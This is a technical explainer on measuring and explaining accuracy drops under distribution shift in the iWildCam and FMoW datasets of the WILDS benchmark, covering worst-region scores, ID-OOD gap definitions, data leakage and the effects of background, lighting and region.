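| Region | Images | Model A: correct | Model A: accuracy | Model B: correct | Model B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 3,600 | 2,160 | 60% | 2,016 | 56% |
| Europe | 2,700 | 1,620 | 60% | 1,512 | 56% |
| Asia | 2,300 | 1,380 | 60% | 1,288 | 56% |
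| Africa | 1,100 | 330 | 30% | 550 | 50% |
| Oceania | 300 | 180 | 60% | 168 | 56% |
| **All** | **10,000** | **5,670** | **56.7%** | **5,534** | **55.3%** |

Model A has the higher average, but its worst-region accuracy, in Africa, is only 30%, against 50% for model B. The average can rise while accuracy in the worst region falls. If model A gained two points in each of the other four regions and lost ten in Africa, its average would rise by about 0.7 points. Real models also have a gap between average and worst-region accuracy. The standard model in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* averages 67.1% but reaches only 47.6% in its worst region.

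Worst-region accuracy is also incomplete, because it measures only the worst region. Model A's accuracy in Europe could fall from 60% to 31% without changing the score, so the score is best read together with the average.

The world average hides differences between regions, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues caution that the choice of regions in FMoW-WILDS might also obscure worse performance in parts of a region. This is a real possibility in Africa, where many of the sites are in four countries. A model could do fairly well in Algeria and Egypt and badly in Ethiopia, and the African score would barely reflect the difference.

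The choice of score also changes what a drop between the ID and OOD tests means. When a study compares average accuracy on both, the main difference is the passage of time. *Accuracy on the Line* compares average accuracy on the ID test with accuracy in the worst region of the OOD test, which is usually Africa. As the paper points out, this comparison includes two changes, from earlier years to later ones and from a worldwide mixture of images to a single region.

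### How precisely the test measures accuracy in Africa

Since Africa is usually the worst region, the main score often depends on the African test images alone. Koh and colleagues show their number only as a bar in a chart, but their published accuracies allow an estimate. The standard model was right on 53.0% of all OOD test images and 32.3% of the African ones. Its accuracy elsewhere was about 55.7%, allowing for the small number of images from Oceania. If *a* is Africa's share of the test set, then

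$$32.3\,a + 55.7\,(1-a) = 53.0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{2.7}{23.4} \approx 0.115$$

This is about 2,550 of the 22,108 images. The scores of the three other training methods in the same paper give similar shares, between 11% and 12%.

For an accuracy of 32.3% on 2,550 independent images, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.323 \times 0.677}{2550}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points in either direction. The margin for the average over the whole test set is only 0.7 points. The true margin for Africa is probably wider than 1.8, because the images are not independent. A site may appear several times, and a model that mistakes a school for a factory in one image will often do so in the next. If every African site supplied two images and the model always got both right or both wrong, the margin would be 2.6 points.

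Accuracy also varies between training runs. When Koh and colleagues trained the standard model three times from different random starting points, its accuracy in Africa had a standard deviation of 1.25 points. A one-point improvement in worst-region accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a new method, especially from a single training run. Two models tested on the same images share some of the sampling error, so comparing them image by image can detect smaller differences than these margins suggest.

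Taking a minimum also lowers the score slightly. Suppose a model's true accuracy were 55% in all five regions and each region had 2,550 test images. By chance, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be about one point below 55%. This hardly matters at present, because the standard model is more than 20 points less accurate in Africa than in any other region. It would matter for a method with similar accuracy in every region, because its worst-region score would slightly understate its true accuracy in its worst region.

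## How the gap between familiar and new data is measured

The simplest measure of how much a distribution shift lowers a model's performance is the ID-OOD gap, the model's ID score minus its OOD score. But a gap can have two causes. A model may do badly at a new camera because the camera is unfamiliar or because its photos are hard to classify. If the camera stands in dense forest and leaves hide half of every animal, even a model trained on thousands of photos from that camera would struggle.

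Suppose a model scores 80% at familiar cameras and 60% at a new one, and is then retrained with labelled photos from the new camera. If its score there rises to 80%, unfamiliarity explains the whole gap. If it rises only to 65%, unfamiliarity explains 5 of the 20 points, and the other 15 remain even after training on that camera's photos. A shift can also lower accuracy without producing a gap if the new camera's photos are easier to classify. For example, a model might score 80% at both old and new cameras, but 95% at the new one if trained on its photos.

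### Gaps that mislead

According to its release notes through *v2.0.0*, the WILDS team considered a dataset of police stops in New York, in which a model predicts whether the person stopped has an illegal weapon. The team studied shifts across locations and racial groups and found large gaps in performance. It did not find that the shifts had caused these gaps, so it left the dataset out of the official benchmark.

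*Accuracy on the Line* separates a dataset's difficulty from its unfamiliarity by testing models trained on neither of the datasets being compared. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later replica of it. Models trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on the replica. The paper also tests models trained only on ImageNet, with no further training, so that neither set has an advantage. These models also do worse on the replica, but by a smaller margin. The paper concludes that the usual drop comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from the replica being harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both.

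A small gap can also result from a poor ID score. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues tried invariant risk minimisation, a training method meant to find features that work the same way at every camera. Its macro F1 fell by only 7.3 points between familiar and new cameras, from 22.4 to 15.1. The standard model's fell by 16.0 points, from 47.0 to 31.0, but it scored far higher on both sets of cameras. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report ID and OOD scores together, which exposes such cases.

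### Three kinds of ID reference

Ideally, the ID score would show how well a model could do on the test data if those data were familiar. Let *S*(A → B) be the score of a model trained on data from A and tested on data from B. The OOD score is *S*(train → test), and there are three main ways to define the ID score it is compared with.

| Comparison | ID score | What stays the same | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
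| Train-to-train | *S*(train → train) | The model | The two test sets may differ in difficulty |
| Test-to-test | *S*(test → test) | The source of the test images | A whole training set from the test source |
| Mixed-to-test | *S*(mixed → test) | The source of the test images, and usually the amount of training data | Some labelled data from the test source, which make it only partly familiar |

In a train-to-train comparison, developers train only one model and score it on held-out images from its training sources and on images from new sources. This comparison does not control for differences in difficulty between the two sets.

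A test-to-test comparison controls for difficulty but can understate the harm done by the shift. The OOD test set of iWildCam has only a third as many photos as the training set, and some of them would have to be held out for testing. A model trained on the rest might do worse for lack of data. Cutting the official training set to the same size would be fairer, but both models would then be weaker than the full-data model that people want to know about.

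In a mixed-to-test comparison, developers replace part of the usual training data with data from the test source, then score the new model on test images it has not trained on. This takes less data from the test source than training on that source alone, but it tends to underestimate how well a model could do there.

Two other WILDS datasets show the range of results. In Camelyon17, a model has to find tumour tissue in slides from a new hospital. When Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They consider this 11.9-point gain an underestimate of the gap, because one slide adds so little training data, but moving more would have left too few for testing. In PovertyMap, a model estimates the wealth of African villages from satellite images. The correlation between its estimates and the survey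 results was 0.82 in familiar countries and 0.78 in new ones. With training data from all the countries, the correlation in those same new countries was 0.83, so there is no sign that they were inherently harder.

### The 2021 baselines

Koh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on iWildCam and a DenseNet-121 on FMoW, both standard image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They used ordinary ERM, with 12 passes through the data on iWildCam and up to 50 on FMoW. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, which change the random starting weights and the order of the images. The table gives the averages in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

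| Task and score | ID test | OOD test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 16.0 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7 (0.3) | 71.6 (2.5) | 4.1 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7 (0.65) | 53.0 (0.55) | 6.7 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3 (0.92) | 32.3 (1.25) | 26.0 |

All four gaps are train-to-train. In each task, the score that gives extra weight to rare species or to the worst-served region falls much further than average accuracy. On new cameras, the model's accuracy drops by about a twentieth and its macro F1 by a third.

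The macro F1 gap is also measured more precisely, relative to its size, than the accuracy gap on iWildCam. With three runs per model, training randomness alone gives the 16.0-point macro F1 gap a standard error of about 1.1 points. The standard error of the accuracy gap is about 1.5 points, more than a third of the gap itself. Neither figure includes the uncertainty from which cameras happened to be in the test set.

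### Dividing the satellite gap

For FMoW, Koh and colleagues also ran a mixed-to-test comparison, keeping the training set the same size but taking half of the images from before 2013 and half from 2013 onwards. On the OOD test, average accuracy rose from 53.0% to 57.4%, and worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%. Accuracy fell slightly on the ID test, for which the model had half as many training images from the matching period. Average accuracy there went from 59.7% to 59.0%, and worst-region accuracy from 58.3% to 56.9%.

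These results make it possible to divide the train-to-train gap into a part that mixed training removes and a part that remains:

$$\underbrace{S(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - S(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{58.3\,-\,32.3\,=\,26.0} = \underbrace{S(\text{mixed}\to\text{test}) - S(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{48.6\,-\,32.3\,=\,16.3} + \underbrace{S(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - S(\text{mixed}\to\text{test})}_{58.3\,-\,48.6\,=\,9.7}$$

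Mixed training removes 63% of the drop in worst-region accuracy and about two thirds of the drop in average accuracy (4.4 of 6.7 points). Koh and colleagues conclude that the drop is largely due to the shift across time and region, not to a change in the intrinsic difficulty of the images.

Although the arithmetic is exact, the 16.3 points cannot be attributed solely to the shift, or the 9.7 points solely to difficulty.

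Half of the mixed model's training images are old, and the newer half reaches back to 2013, while the test images date from 2016 and 2017. A model trained entirely on recent images might do better, in which case some of the 9.7 points would be due to the shift. The newer images may also differ from the older ones in more than date. If they include a larger share of African sites, some of the 16.3 points would come from a fuller sample of Africa, and older African images would have given that part of the gain too.

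A more awkward problem is that the worst region differs between the two tests. Africa is worst in the OOD test, at 32.3%, but among the best in the ID test, at 69.1%, where Europe and Asia score lowest. The 26.0-point gap therefore compares one region in the earlier period with another in the later one. In Africa alone, accuracy falls by 36.8 points. Koh and colleagues report that the mixed model scores 48.6% in its worst region, so it must score at least that in Africa. Mixed training therefore recovers at least 16.3 of the 36.8 points, leaving at most 20.5.

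The size of the remainder also depends on which models are used to calculate it. The 9.7 points come from comparing two models, each on a different test set. The mixed model, which trained on images from both periods, can be scored on both test sets. Its worst-region accuracy is 56.9% on the ID test and 48.6% on the OOD test, a gap of 8.3 points. Both gaps suggest that the later test would be somewhat harder in its worst region even for a model with recent training data, but neither isolates difficulty from other factors.

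The experiment shows that a network can score higher on the images from the worst region. The same kind of network, trained on the same number of images, classifies 50% more of them correctly when some of its training data are recent.

### How the mix of species moves the scores

For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues ran only the train-to-train comparison in the WILDS paper, because they had divided a large number of cameras at random, which should make the training and test cameras about equally difficult. They expected the macro F1 gap to be large enough to hold up in a test-to-test comparison. However, they noted that cameras vary a great deal, and left it to others to measure the gap by the stricter methods.

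Random assignment makes two groups of cameras equal on average, but a single draw can be uneven, especially with 48 cameras that differ so much in how many photos they took. The validation sets come from the same random division as the test sets, so the gap should be about as large on both. Any difference between the two gaps gives an idea of how uneven the draw was.

| iWildCam baseline | ID | OOD | Gap in points |
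|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, validation sets | 48.8 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| Macro F1, test sets | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy, validation sets | 82.5 | 62.7 | 19.8 |
| Accuracy, test sets | 75.7 | 71.6 | 4.1 |

The accuracy gap is almost five times as large on the validation sets as on the test sets. The model has lower accuracy but higher macro F1 on the new cameras in the validation set than on those in the test set. Choosing the model by its macro F1 on the OOD validation set may have raised that score a little, but it can't explain the lower accuracy. Accuracy can differ this much even with the same cameras. The ID validation and ID test photos come from the training cameras on different days, and accuracy on them differs by 6.8 points, which is more than the accuracy gap between the ID and OOD test sets.

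Koh and colleagues attribute these swings partly to the mix of species and to the smaller share of empty photos in the OOD validation set. A model that recognises 90% of empty photos and 55% of photos with animals in every test set would have an accuracy of 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 55 = 70.8% on a set that is 45% empty. On a set that is only 20% empty, its accuracy would be 62.0%, even though it recognises both kinds of photo as well as before.

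The mix of species also affects macro F1, both because some species are missing from some splits and because a species' F1 depends on how common it is in a split. Suppose a model finds 80% of the ocelots and mistakes 1% of other photos for ocelots. If ocelots make up 5% of the photos, their F1 is 80%. If they make up 0.5%, there are more photos wrongly labeled as ocelots than real photos of ocelots, and F1 drops to 42%.

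Recall does not have this problem, because it is computed only from photos that show the species. Averaging recall over the species that two splits share would therefore be a useful check on the gap, though it would ignore false alarms. The 16-point gap in macro F1 is good evidence that performance drops on new cameras, since the validation sets show a gap in the same direction, but without such a check its exact size is unreliable. The 4.1-point gap in accuracy is a poor measure of that drop.

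### Photos from one burst on both sides

The ID score can also be wrong because the ID test is too easy. This happened in the first version of iWildCam-WILDS, which was split photo by photo, so photos from the same burst ended up in both the training and ID test sets.

About 90% of the photos from these cameras went into training, so if a test photo came from a burst of three, there was about a 99% chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set. A model could therefore score well by associating a certain arrangement of branches and shadows with the label "impala".

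According to the WILDS release notes, version 1.1 of the benchmark fixed this in March 2021 by splitting the photos by date. Koh and colleagues report scores for the standard model before and after the change, and these differ so much that they look like results from two different tasks.

| iWildCam baseline | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1, ID test | 82.5 | 47.0 |
| Macro F1, OOD test | 27.8 | 31.0 |
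| Gap in macro F1 | 54.7 | 16.0 |
| Accuracy, ID test | 96.5 | 75.7 |
| Accuracy, OOD test | 62.9 | 71.6 |
| Gap in accuracy | 33.6 | 4.1 |

The team also drew a new random split of the cameras, removed some photos and categories, and doubled the height and width of the input images. The larger images improved accuracy and macro F1 "across the board", so they can't explain why the ID scores fell sharply. The leak is by far the most likely explanation, though the table doesn't isolate its effect. Most of the original gap apparently came from the ID test rather than from the new cameras.

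*Accuracy on the Line* found another symptom. It plotted many fine-tuned models by their ID and OOD scores on the first version, and the points formed a nearly vertical line. Almost all the models had high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely, so the ID score was useless for telling good models from bad ones. The experiments on the two versions also differed in image size and some training settings, but the paper expresses confidence that the change of split was the main cause.

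Similar leaks occur elsewhere in wildlife research. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2025), which introduces a dataset for recognising individual animals, reports that random splits put photos from one encounter into both training and test sets and inflate the results. Where dates are available, it picks a cut-off date for each animal and uses earlier photos for training and later ones for testing.

This is stricter than the current iWildCam split, which divides the dates at random. An ID test day may fall between two training days, when the same animals were around and the same leaves were on the trees. *Accuracy on the Line* also points out that some near-duplicates remain, particularly empty photos that one camera took at similar times of day. The ID score of 47.0 therefore probably still slightly overestimates how well the model would do at the same cameras in a later season. FMoW-WILDS has no comparable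 leak, because its ID test images are of sites absent from the training set.

### Choosing a model without looking at the test

On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues tried three learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, and three strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the nine combinations for 12 passes through the data, and the model after each pass is a candidate, which makes 108 in total. Which candidate is picked affects the gap, because the one that does best at familiar cameras may not be the best at new ones.

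Koh and colleagues used the OOD validation set to select the WILDS baseline models. For each combination of settings, they kept the model from the training pass that scored best on this set, then picked the combination with the best of these scores. The selected model therefore benefits indirectly from labelled data from new sources, even though ERM ignores domains during training. They describe this as an implicit but mild use of the domain information.

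They also measured how much it helps by repeating the choice with the ID validation set.

| Score and validation set used for the choice | ID test | OOD test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam macro F1, chosen on ID data | 47.2 | 29.8 | 17.4 |
| iWildCam macro F1, chosen on OOD data | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| FMoW worst-region accuracy, chosen on ID data | 58.0 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| FMoW worst-region accuracy, chosen on OOD data | 57.4 | 32.8 | 24.6 |

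The FMoW figures differ slightly from the main baselines, presumably because they come from separate runs. In both tasks, selecting models on OOD data rather than ID data raises the OOD score by about one point, roughly the standard deviation between training runs, and narrows the gap by about one and a half points. The reported gap for the same training method will therefore tend to be slightly larger when models are selected on ID data.

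The choice of which version of a model to evaluate can also distort the gap. In the first version of iWildCam-WILDS, the OOD validation score levelled off earlier in training than the ID score. In one of three runs of DeepCORAL, which trains a network to produce similar features at different cameras, the selection rule picked a version from so early in training that its ID scores were low. Low ID scores like these make the gap look smaller without any gain in robustness.

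The OOD validation score also does not predict the OOD test score. On FMoW, the standard model's worst-region accuracy was 48.9% on the validation images, which date from 2013 to 2015, and 32.3% on the later test images. The validation set is useful for ranking candidate models, and Koh and colleagues urge developers to keep the OOD test set for the final evaluation. Developers who compared many candidates on the test set and reported the best would be fitting their choice to those particular cameras or sites.

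### Datasets chosen for their drops

WILDS included only datasets with large performance drops, so the gaps in these two tasks cannot be used to estimate how much a typical shift lowers performance. Koh and colleagues examined other realistic shifts and left them out because they caused no appreciable drop. These included shifts across product categories and time in Amazon reviews, and across users and time in Yelp reviews.

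The WILDS paper also tested BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, on a task in which models had to identify the kinds of object present in each image. Changes in weather, time and place caused no substantial drop in performance. Earlier studies of BDD100K had found that such changes can harm models that must locate or outline objects. Whether a shift lowers performance can thus depend on the task as much as on the images. With a harder task on the same photos, BDD100K might have been included in the benchmark.

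WILDS left a dataset out of the main benchmark if the cause of its performance drop was unclear, even if the drop was large. In ENCODE, a genetics dataset, a model must predict where certain proteins bind to DNA in new types of cell. The team could not train a model that worked on all the cell types at once, even with all of them in the training data. The poor results on new cell types might therefore reflect a weak model or missing information, so WILDS offers ENCODE only as an additional dataset.

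Choosing datasets by their measured drop also favours those where chance made the drop look large. This is less of a concern for iWildCam, because the team redrew the split after admitting the dataset and still found a considerable gap in macro F1. Comparisons between training methods are less affected, because all the methods are evaluated on the same test. But ERM was known to do badly on these datasets, so a method that beats it there may offer no improvement where ERM already performs adequately.

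## Why accuracy falls at new cameras, in later years and in Africa

A new camera differs from the training cameras in background, angle, lighting and hardware, and different animals walk past it. Satellite images from later years differ from earlier ones because towns grow, new satellites come into service and the mix of places in the data may change. To find out which of these differences lowers accuracy, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed. They have done this for the backgrounds of camera-trap photos and for the years that the satellite training set covers. Most of the other explanations rest on comparisons between existing groups of images, or are conjectures.

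Koh and colleagues note that iWildCam's cameras vary drastically in lighting, angle, background, vegetation, colour and species. They conjecture that accuracy falls at new cameras because models learn to associate particular species with particular places. Other experiments provide evidence for and against this.

### Cropping the background away

Beery and colleagues designed the experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* to measure the effect of a new location within one region, where the animals and plants stay much the same. They randomly picked 20 camera locations in the American Southwest, which supplied 57,868 photos. They trained on ten locations, tested on nine new ones and used the last for validation. At the ten training locations, photos from even days went into training and photos from odd days into the ID test. Splitting the photos at a single date had made the task harder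 in another way, because the vegetation and animals change with the seasons.

"Recognition in Terra Incognita" compared a network trained on whole photos with one trained on crops that showed little more than the animal. It also tested giving each burst of photos a single answer, the network's most confident one from any frame. The table gives the share of wrong answers, leaving out empty photos.

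| What the network classified | Familiar locations | New locations | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photos | 19.1% | 41.0% | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Whole photos, by burst | 17.7% | 34.5% | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| Cropped animals | 8.1% | 19.6% | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Cropped animals, by burst | 7.1% | 15.8% | 8.7 | 2.2 |

Cropping halves the number of extra errors at new locations, which suggests that many of them come from what lies outside the box around the animal. But cropping also enlarges small animals and removes the need to find them in the picture. That helps at familiar locations too, where the error rate falls by more than half. The gap doesn't shrink in relative terms, since the cropped model still makes more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. Something inside the crop must therefore change as well, such as the light, the angle, the camera's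 image quality or the vegetation right around the animal.

Including empty photos barely changed the error rates, which were 20.8% and 41.1%, so having to recognise them does not seem to be the problem. A detector that only had to find animals, without naming them, showed a smaller drop in performance at new locations. Its average precision, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from about 77% to 71% on single frames, and by less than one point when it could use whole bursts.

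Some of the gap may reflect harder photos at the nine test locations. *WildIng* tested CLIP on crops from the same dataset without any training on camera traps. CLIP's accuracy was 39.1% on the locations that Beery and colleagues had used for training and 34.7% on the new ones, although both groups were unfamiliar to it. Training an adapter (a small set of extra layers on top of CLIP) on the first group raised these figures to 79.5% and 69.1%. The two gaps are hard to compare directly because the accuracy levels differ so much, but part of the 10-point gap is probably due to harder photos.

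### Pasting animals onto other backgrounds

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, cut animals out of the iWildCam-WILDS training photos and pasted them onto backgrounds from other training cameras. A model trained on the resulting photos can no longer use a particular tree as a sign of a particular species. In one version, the new background could come from any training camera, and in the other, only from a camera that had also photographed the same species. The researchers did not change the test photos.

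| Training photos | Macro F1, ID test | Macro F1, OOD test | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.5 | 30.2 | 16.3 |
| Pasted onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 12.4 |
| Pasted onto backgrounds from cameras with the same species | 50.2 | 36.5 | 13.7 |

The OOD score rises by 4.5 points in one version and 6.3 in the other, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. This increase is the best evidence that models' reliance on backgrounds causes some of their errors at new cameras.

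It is harder to say how many. Some of the gain may come from greater variety of any kind in the training photos. Gao and colleagues also tried general-purpose changes to the photos and training methods meant to ignore differences between cameras, and the best of these reached 33.3. But pasting removes the cue imperfectly, because a pasted animal keeps the lighting of its old camera and may have visible edges. A perfect version of the experiment might gain more. In either version, a gap of 12 to 14 points remains.

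The backgrounds also contain useful information. Wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala, so a model should guess differently for a photo of dry savanna than for one of leafy Guatemalan forest. It should use the type of habitat while ignoring how the trees are arranged. Habitat helps most when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Pasting an elephant into any background destroys this clue, while pasting it only into places where elephants occur roughly preserves it. Gao and colleagues attribute the 1.8-point difference between the two OOD scores to this.

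The pasting also helped a large CLIP model, though less. Its OOD macro F1 rose from 43.5 to 45.5, so extensive pretraining had apparently reduced the model's reliance on backgrounds but not removed it.

### Why more photos from the same cameras help little

A model learns the wrong cue when an incidental detail often appears alongside a species in the training set. Suppose only two training cameras stand in forest, and both have a fallen log in view. The log then looks like evidence for forest animals. A thousand more photos from the same two cameras would include the same logs, so only photos from more cameras can break the association.

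Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. They describe each camera's background by *p* numbers, some for the habitat and the rest for incidental details, and assume unlimited photos from each of *D* training cameras. If *D* is smaller than *p*, the expected squared error at new cameras exceeds that of the best possible linear model by at least

$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(1-\frac{D}{p}\right)$$

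Here *τ*² is the variation in backgrounds between cameras, *γ*² is the ratio of that variation to the variation within one camera, and ‖*β*‖² measures how strongly the habitat affects the correct answer. The formula omits the number of photos because the result holds even with infinitely many. In the team's simulations *p* was 505, which makes the factor in brackets 0.98 for 10 cameras and 0.52 for 243, the number in the iWildCam training set. Nobody knows the right *p* for real forests, so these values only illustrate how slowly the error falls as cameras are added.

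The results from the American Southwest fit this account. When Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the photos from each training location, accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. The last doubling added only 0.4 points. They also estimated that, to reach a given error rate, a network needs about 500 examples of a species at familiar locations and about 10,000 at new ones. These estimates are rough, since the fitted lines behind them explain only about a quarter of the variation between species.

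Beery and colleagues found little difference between training on one location and on ten, given the same number of examples. This is consistent with the claim that more cameras help, because with *p* at 505, the factor in brackets would only fall from 0.998 to 0.980, far too little to notice. They expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten locations.

### Light, infrared and viewpoint

At night, many camera traps use infrared light and record grey images, while others use a white flash and record colour images. The same bobcat can therefore look quite different at two cameras.

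Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SATOYAMACT*, tested the effect of light on photos and video frames from the Japanese countryside. The dataset has 12,642 cropped images of animals from three regions, about three quarters of them in night infrared. To keep the species constant, they measured only how well models recognised sika deer. Going from colour to infrared was harder than the reverse: a model trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in infrared images, while one trained on infrared recognised 75% of the deer in daytime images. These figures don't show how much the change of light lowered accuracy, because that would require a comparison with models trained and tested under the same light.

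The change from day to night probably explains less of the drop in accuracy in iWildCam than these figures suggest, because both the training and test cameras take photos day and night. Lighting would matter mainly if a new camera had a different kind of flash or took an unusual share of its photos at night. Koh and colleagues name lighting as a likely factor but did not measure its effect.

The evidence on viewpoint is weaker still. Beery and colleagues' network classified a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon with 84% confidence, but one example can't show how common such errors are. In one region of the Japanese dataset, a simple classifier scored 66% at the upper edge of a broadleaf wood but only 47% in a field when the position tested was absent from training. However, these positions differ in vegetation and species as well as viewpoint. Isolating viewpoint would require photographs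 of the same animals at the same spot from several angles.

### A different mix of species at each camera

The mix of species at each camera shifts the scores directly. It can also cause a model to learn false associations between species and backgrounds, because a species that appears at only one training camera always has the same background.

In the American Southwest, the overall mix of species was similar at the familiar and the new test locations, so Beery and colleagues think differences in that mix probably don't explain the loss of accuracy at the new ones. But each location still had its own mix, so a model could learn false associations between locations and species.

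On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues gave every class the same total weight in training, so that common animals no longer dominated. Macro F1 fell to 42.2 on the ID test and 26.2 on the OOD test, both 4.8 points below ordinary training, so the gap stayed at 16.0 points. The imbalance between common and rare species therefore doesn't seem to cause the gap, or at least this remedy doesn't reduce it. Reweighting doesn't remove false associations between species and backgrounds, though, because a species photographed by only one camera still appears against only one background, however much weight its photos get.

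The Japanese data contain larger differences. Raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, deer and wild boar in Wakayama, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka. A model trained on Mie and Shizuoka labelled some of Wakayama's hares, boars and raccoon dogs as deer, with 97 to 99% confidence. Deer are the most common animal in the dataset, so a model that has learned which animals are likely could be expected to make this kind of error. But the paper presents these cases as examples and doesn't measure how much of the drop in accuracy they explain.

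### From a new camera to a new region

All the iWildCam test cameras come from the same projects as the training cameras. Accuracy falls more in tests that move a model to another region or continent, but those tests also change more things at once.

Inoshita and colleagues trained models on two of their regions and tested them on the third. A fully retrained image network reached 88.4% in Mie, 95.7% in Shizuoka and 72.5% in Wakayama. They repeated the test with three other combinations of pretrained network and training method, and Wakayama always came last, 16 to 27 points behind the average of the other two. Wakayama also trailed Shizuoka, 72.2% to 93.5%, when the team left out Mie, the only region that supplied photos instead of video, so the difference in format probably doesn't explain the gap.

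They conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and not in any particular model. Their other results suggest that much of it comes from unfamiliarity with the region. When they held out single camera positions in Wakayama and trained the same kind of network on the other positions there, accuracy at the held-out positions was between 78% and 98%, compared with 72.5% for the network trained without any images from Wakayama.

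There are two reasons to be cautious about this advantage. Neighbouring cameras may film the same individual animals, which would make the held-out positions easier. The advantage also disappeared when the team trained only a simple classifier on fixed image features. That classifier scored 47% to 76% at the held-out positions, compared with 59% for Wakayama as a whole without any local training data.

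*WildIng* tests a move between continents. It trained a CLIP adapter on photos from the Serengeti in Tanzania, where the model reached an accuracy of 84.8%. On crops from the new test locations in the American Southwest, accuracy was 16.2%. The drop of nearly 69 points can't be attributed to scenery alone, because the two datasets also contain different species. CLIP can choose a label it never trained on, since it compares the image with written names, but it was not trained on camera-trap photos of the new species.

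The adapter trained in Africa scored 16.2% on the American photos, while one trained at other American locations reached 69.1%, so the photos are not especially hard. CLIP without any adapter reached 34.7%, so adding the adapter trained in Africa made the model worse in America. That adapter had learned something specific to the Serengeti, such as its species, its landscape or both.

The *WildIng* model adds a written description of each animal's appearance, which another AI model generates from the photo. It scored 90.7% in the Serengeti and 40.0% at the American test locations. The descriptions seem to transfer to new locations better than image features alone, but 40.0% is only slightly above the 37.6% that Long-CLIP, the pretrained model WildIng builds on, scored without any camera-trap training.

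The Serengeti experiment does not separate the effects of new backgrounds and unseen species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery and colleagues attribute such failures to both, but unseen species do not affect the iWildCam-WILDS scores.

### Satellite accuracy by region and year

In the satellite task, accuracy falls in every region after the training period, but it falls far more in Africa. The table shows the accuracy of Koh and colleagues' standard FMoW model, which was trained on images from 2002 to 2012.

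| Region | ID test, 2002–2012 | OOD test, 2016–2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |

Average accuracy also falls further as images get newer. On the validation sites, it was 61.2% for images from the training years and 59.5% for images from 2013 to 2015, a loss of 1.7 points. On the test sites, it was 6.7 points lower for images from 2016 and 2017 than for images from the training years, and 11.6 points lower, at 48.1%, for images from 2017 alone.

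Koh and colleagues' model trained on a mixture of old and newer images reached 54.3% on the 2017 images, a gain of 6.2 points, compared with 4.4 points on the whole OOD test. Old training data therefore caused part of the loss, and lowered accuracy more in the most distant year. Even this model scored 4.7 points lower on the 2017 images than on the ID test, so those images may also be harder to classify.

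*Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark for changes over time, found a similar pattern in FMoW-Time, its own version of the data. Accuracy was 58.1% on the ID test and 54.1% on later images, and it was higher in years closer to the training period. *Wild-Time* concludes that the shift caused the drop, not a difference in difficulty. A steady decline fits that view, but it would also appear if the images became gradually harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes measures intended to separate these two possibilities and tests them on FMoW-Time. It describes the changes in this dataset as a combination of time and place, so a yearly average can fall because the world has changed or because the dataset covers different places each year.

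### Why Africa falls behind only in later images

Africa is one of the model's two best regions on the early images, so the model is not simply bad at African images. On later images, accuracy in Africa fell by 26 points more than in Oceania, the region with the next largest fall. Time alone would have lowered accuracy by similar amounts everywhere. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, because time and region together have an effect that neither has alone.

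The experiment with mixed training years supports this. With newer images in the training set, accuracy in the worst region of the OOD test was 8.8 points below the average, compared with 20.7 points without them. Koh and colleagues take this to mean that there is no large difference between regions without a shift in time, although 8.8 points is still considerable. The experiment shows that newer training images help, but not what the old ones lacked. The explanations below suggest what that might be, but none has been tested directly.

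Africa and Oceania have the fewest training images of the five regions. Koh and colleagues argue that the number of images alone can't explain the African result, because Oceania does not suffer in the same way. Oceania has the highest accuracy on the later images, but it also has the second-largest fall, after Africa. A shortage of images may make a model more vulnerable to change without being enough to produce Africa's 37-point fall.

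Africa supplies an estimated 11.5% of the OOD test images, but its share of the early images must be much smaller. The model's accuracy on early African images is near 70%, so a large share of them would have raised the ID average above 59.7%. If the Americas supplied a quarter of the ID test, for example, Africa and Oceania together could supply at most about 5%. The later African images may therefore show countries and kinds of site that the early ones barely covered. In that case, the drop in accuracy would be due more to unfamiliar places than to the later years.

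The small sample also makes the early African score of 69.1% uncertain. With 300 independent images, the margin of error would be about 5 points in either direction, far too little to explain the fall in accuracy.

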